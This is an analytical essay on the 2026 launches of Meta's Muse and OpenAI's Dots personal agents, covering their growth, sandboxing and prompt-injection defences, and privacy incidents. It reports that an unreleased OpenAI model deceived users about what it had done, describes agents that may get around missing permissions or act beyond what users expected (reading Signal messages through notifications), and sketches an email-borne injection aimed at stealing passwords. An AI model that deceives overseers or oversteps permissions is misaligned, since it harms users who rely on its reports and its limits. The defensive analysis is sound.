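By 18 September, Muse had reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. In late November, 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026) gave unsourced estimates of 14 million downloads and 11.2 million accounts. If both account figures are about right, growth slowed sharply after the first six weeks.

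Meta promoted Muse heavily to the more than 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Reuters). It also advertised on screens in the New York subway. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no comparable base of existing users to promote it to. No public figures separate the downloads that followed an advertisement from the rest, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of Muse's growth came from advertising.

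Advertising explains Muse's downloads better than it explains continued use. Meta disclosed that about a quarter of account holders return each day, or roughly 2.8 million people if the November estimate is correct. But Muse also sends unsolicited messages, which may bring people back whether or not they find the agent useful.

### How Meta tried to contain mistakes

Sheasha describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Each user gets a separate virtual machine in the cloud, which stores their files and the passwords and keys for the services they connect. The agent works in a sealed-off part of this machine called a container, with its own file system and restricted network access. Even with full control of the container, the agent has no special power over the rest of the machine, where Meta keeps the passwords and the safety programs.

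Muse might open an email containing a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Meta trained the model to recognise such prompt injections, and separate models inspect its inputs and outputs. If both defences fail, the agent still cannot copy the passwords into a reply, because it never has access to the real ones. A process called the Sentinel, which the agent cannot override, also controls every interaction with the outside world. Muse is supposed to ask for the user's approval before sending email or buying something.

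On launch day Meta opened its bug bounty to everyone, offering up to $300,000 for reporting a security flaw, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. The bounty is better evidence of Meta's confidence than the description of the design, because anyone can test the system and Meta has to pay if they break it. It resembles the costly signals that CSET described in *Decoding Intentions*.

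A container is much less useful against bad decisions an agent makes with powers the user has given it. If someone connects a Facebook account and asks Muse to sell a bicycle, Muse can accept far too low a price without leaving its container. Sheasha warned that Muse would still make mistakes. He acknowledged that before the launch, when employees gave Muse their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, the results "didn't always work out as planned".

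The separate machines also did not keep the user's data from Meta. In August Zuckerberg wrote that people should have a fully private mode in which not even Meta could see their information. The Confidential VM, the option that would provide this, was not yet available when Axios described Muse on 25 September (Fried, 2026, *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy*). Meta could also use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they changed the default setting. So Meta built strong protection against outside attackers before the launch but left the strongest protection against its own access for later.

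### OpenAI's Dots, 21 days later

OpenAI announced Dots at its developer conference on 29 September. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, called the product an answer to Muse. Muse's success may have affected when OpenAI launched Dots and how it presented it, but is unlikely to have affected the decision to make an agent. Such a system takes more than three weeks to build, and OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator in February and had said it was building a replacement.

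Muse was also not the first consumer agent to attract attention that year. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a report by the newsletter Platformer, mentions two others that people direct by message, Town and Instinct. Platformer's Casey Newton had tried Town in the summer, and Instinct had more recently drawn much attention in Silicon Valley.

Each user gets one agent, called a dot, with its own cloud computer and browser. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and work on a goal around the clock. In a short trial, Newton's dot declined an invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and helped complete an insurance form by looking up the lease and checking the budget. It impressed him more than the other agents he had tried.

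Dots also does unprompted research, such as looking for an invoice the user forgot to send. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), it can use only read-only tools during this work, so it cannot send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Prompt injection exploits an agent's ability to send things out, and OpenAI has thus removed that ability when the user is least likely to be watching.

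A malicious email could still influence what the agent suggests doing next, so OpenAI separately checks any action that follows the research. Users must approve purchases and make any password changes themselves.

| | Muse at launch | Dots at launch |
|---|---|---|
| First users | Adults in the United States | Pro and Business Premium subscribers in eligible markets |
| Permissions | Connected apps, plus access to the user's devices | More than 4,000 apps, plus the user's laptop if allowed |
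| Approvals | Email and purchases | Purchases, with separate checks on actions that follow background research |
| Isolation | Own cloud machine, with the agent sealed off from passwords | Own cloud machine, with read-only background research |
| Income | A small fee from transactions in future; optional plans at $20 and $100 a month | Subscriptions |

Grush (2026) wrote in Android Authority, in *4 major reasons you won't catch me using Meta's Muse*, that the abilities of Google's Gemini Spark are mostly tied to Google's own services and similar tools, while Meta gives Muse much deeper control of apps and devices. An agent with fewer connections has fewer ways to do harm, whatever approvals it asks for. xAI also has a personal agent, Grok Bot. Too little is public about the approvals, isolation and data use of Spark, Grok Bot and Instinct to say whether Meta's and OpenAI's precautions are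 the safety baseline for personal agents or only the practice of two large firms.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, less than 24 hours before announcing Dots, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of problems found in testing, including that the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions. TechSpot described the decision as a delay, while the summary of Platformer's report says OpenAI had scrapped the model.

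An agent is more useful if it keeps trying after its first attempt fails, but this persistence also makes it more likely to find a way around a missing permission. If the agent then misreports what it did, the user may never learn that anything went wrong. While users can see a chatbot's false claim on the screen and question it, they rarely watch an agent that works overnight.

OpenAI ran Dots on the older GPT-6 Astra, which it considered much better aligned. In 2025, despite testers' doubts, it had released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. This time researchers' concerns did stop a model, while a competitor's agent was getting most of the attention.

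The decision is good evidence that competition does not always override testing, although OpenAI probably gave up less than it seems. The company already had a model good enough to impress Newton, and it launched the agent on schedule. It also had a commercial reason to keep a deceptive model out of a product that asks people for access to their email. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because of its series of disclosures about agents that misbehaved during tests.

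### A buyer at the door

In late September, a Muse user named Matt Robb posted screenshots of a Facebook Marketplace sale in which Muse had negotiated with a buyer, agreed to a price, given out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. Robb said he learned of the visit only afterwards. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* adds that the item was a keyboard and the buyer had driven half an hour and left angry.

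TechSpot reported that Muse gave out the address without permission, but Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted that Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones he had already given. David Singleton of Meta said the company was looking into the case. He said that in similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission.

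Both accounts may be true. A seller who tells an agent to handle a sale has arguably authorised whatever the sale requires, including giving out an address for collection, but he may still be astonished when a stranger arrives. Asking for approval protects people only if the request describes the action they would object to and comes while they can still stop it. Robb later told Muse to check with him before agreeing to a pickup, a rule that Meta could have made the default.

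Meta also used human contractors to handle some of Muse's telephone calls in an internal experiment. It ended the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns and one contractor made a racist remark during a call. The decision shows that Meta's employees could get a practice stopped while the product was growing quickly, though it was not a rollback of a public feature. The privacy risk was unusual because people who share their affairs with software may not expect a stranger to read them.

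### Messages from apps that users had not connected

Katie Paul's Reuters report of 18 November, which Internazionale carried, is the best evidence about Muse's failures. She reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse since the launch. Muse sent them messages about childcare they had not requested, products they had not ordered and bank balances that were not theirs. One man who got regular messages about weather and tides for fishing was also sent messages about balances at two financial companies, though he said he had never discussed banking with Muse.

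Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to real people. Only Meta could investigate this by searching its records for an account with the same balances.

Muse's separate machines should make it hard for one person's data to reach someone else. But Sheasha wrote that Muse sends limited data out of each machine to run the model and monitor the service, so a mix-up could in principle happen once the data leaves the machine.

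The number of reports is weak evidence of how common such errors are. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that 2.8 million people use Muse on a given day, that it takes two important actions for each of them, and that one action in 10,000 goes wrong. That would make 560 errors a day, each of which would look isolated to the person who reported it.

Paul's findings about private messages are firmer. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving Muse access to it. Reuters then reproduced this on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, working with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit.

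Signal encrypts messages in transit, but the recipient's phone has to display them in readable form. On Android, Muse read the text from notifications, using a permission that it had by default, according to one employee. On the laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings. Both methods bypassed the Connector, Meta's tool for choosing which apps to link. The virtual machine and the hidden passwords did not prevent this, because Muse took the messages from the user's own device.

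Roberts said that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. This may be technically accurate, but someone who lets an app see notifications has not knowingly connected Signal. Meta had told users they had full control over which apps they connected, but the tests show that this control was incomplete.

### Apple and Amazon set their own limits

Other companies could act before Meta changed Muse. A columnist for Inc. magazine had alleged that Muse read private conversations in the Messages app on his Mac. In the week of the Reuters report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data. A safeguard in the operating system can apply to every agent on the device, including those from firms that would not have added it themselves.

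Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly. TechSpot reported at the end of September that Amazon was also working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Some banks and other retailers have also blocked agents because of the risks.

Amazon's complaint has some merit, because a shop that cannot tell an agent from a customer will find it harder to detect fraud or settle a dispute over an order. But Amazon also has commercial reasons to block agents. Meta hopes to earn a small fee from transactions, and a customer who shops through Muse may never see Amazon's recommendations and advertisements. The blocks are therefore weak evidence that Amazon judged Muse unsafe. They also give developers a reason to disguise their agents, since an agent that identifies itself is easier to block.

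### Privacy groups and Montana's investigation

On 30 September, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, objected to the wide permissions Muse needs and to Meta's default use of people's interactions for AI training. Two days later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, published *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, which pointed out that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest when no such duty exists. A human estate agent or lawyer who disclosed a client's secrets could face legal consequences that have no equivalent for Muse.

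The first known regulatory warning about Muse came on 23 November, 76 days after the launch and five days after the Reuters report. Austin Knudsen, the attorney general of Montana, announced that he was leading an investigation by several states into consumer protection and data privacy. His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request that attorneys general use to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), it asks for every document on

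- how Meta uses data from people who use Muse;
- the creation of any profile or page "for every person in the user's life";
- the use of Muse by minors;
- how well Meta's age verification works.

The investigation will consider whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure. Meta had 30 days to respond, so its answer was not yet due in early December. Knudsen's announcement did not name the other states.

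The demand about profiles concerns people who may never have used Muse. An agent that reads its owner's email will learn about a sister's illness or a friend's divorce, though neither the sister nor the friend has agreed to this. They are in much the same position as the people whose photographs strangers gave to Grok.

Some of the allegations go further than the evidence. MadRobot's headline refers to reports that Muse showed users other people's bank balances, but Reuters could not confirm those reports. 96.7 KISS FM describes another possible way that details spread between accounts, through shared chat links. If that happened, the fault would lie in a sharing feature rather than in the isolation of the virtual machines. Meta's internal records could show what happened, and a civil investigative demand is one way to get them.

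### Dots for $20 a month

On 2 December, 64 days after announcing Dots, OpenAI opened it to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. The first users had included people paying $200 a month for Pro. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also announced that Dots was now available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

OpenAI released Dots in stages, though safety was only part of the reason. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that only Pro subscribers had access at first because the agent needed a lot of computing power and because a limited start would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. OpenAI said it expanded access because its models had become more efficient. As with DALL-E 2's waiting list in 2022, it is hard to tell how long OpenAI would have kept the limit for safety alone.

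OpenAI expanded the agent's powers and its audience on the same day. Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords stored in ChatGPT's own password manager or in 1Password. ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the United States also got Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them. A company that adds users and powers at the same time has less chance to notice a problem with the new powers while few people are exposed.

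OpenAI also loosened its rules for large organisations. In September, Enterprise customers could use Dots only if an administrator turned it on. In December, OpenAI enabled it by default. It still required users to approve purchases, so the change widened access but was not a general retreat from its safeguards.

There is no public evidence that Muse caused the December expansion. Muse had been available to a mass audience for 85 days by then, and OpenAI had good reason to want more users. But Altman had told reporters at the September launch that people should expect a product for billions "someday", so OpenAI had planned to broaden access in any case.

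### Whether safety helped to sell the agents

Meta and OpenAI both made safety part of their marketing. Meta stressed safety at the launch and told users that each agent had its own secure machine. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), has a section on keeping the user in control, with headings for protections, permissions and approvals. Altman and other executives made a point of assuring people that Dots did not use the model OpenAI had just held back.

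Personal agents give companies a stronger reason to do this than image generators or companion chatbots did. A user can enjoy an image generator without trusting its maker, but an agent is of little use to someone who won't connect an email account. Fried made this point about Meta, which had spent years collecting nearly all the data it could and now had to persuade people to give it access to their finances and health records.

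People can understand a promise that they will get their own computer in the cloud, or a request to approve a purchase. They are less likely to notice that a notification permission exposes their Signal messages, or that the default setting lets Meta train on their conversations. Meta was more careful about the protections it could advertise than about the defaults, which fits Askell and colleagues' view that firms compete only on safety that buyers can recognise.

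It is also unclear how much the promises influenced customers. Muse reached the top of the charts with heavy advertising and a free tier, and it passed 10 million downloads despite reports of its failures. No published survey or experiment isolates the effect of the safeguards on people's choice of agent. Companies advertised safety, but there is no good evidence yet that the safer agent wins more users.

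Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections in rejecting calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have reasons to build safe products because they want consumers' trust and fear legal trouble. How much Meta has to fear legally depends on who pays when an agent fails, and its terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. If courts enforce those terms, a person whose agent makes a ruinous purchase will bear much of the loss, and Meta will have less reason to prevent such purchases.
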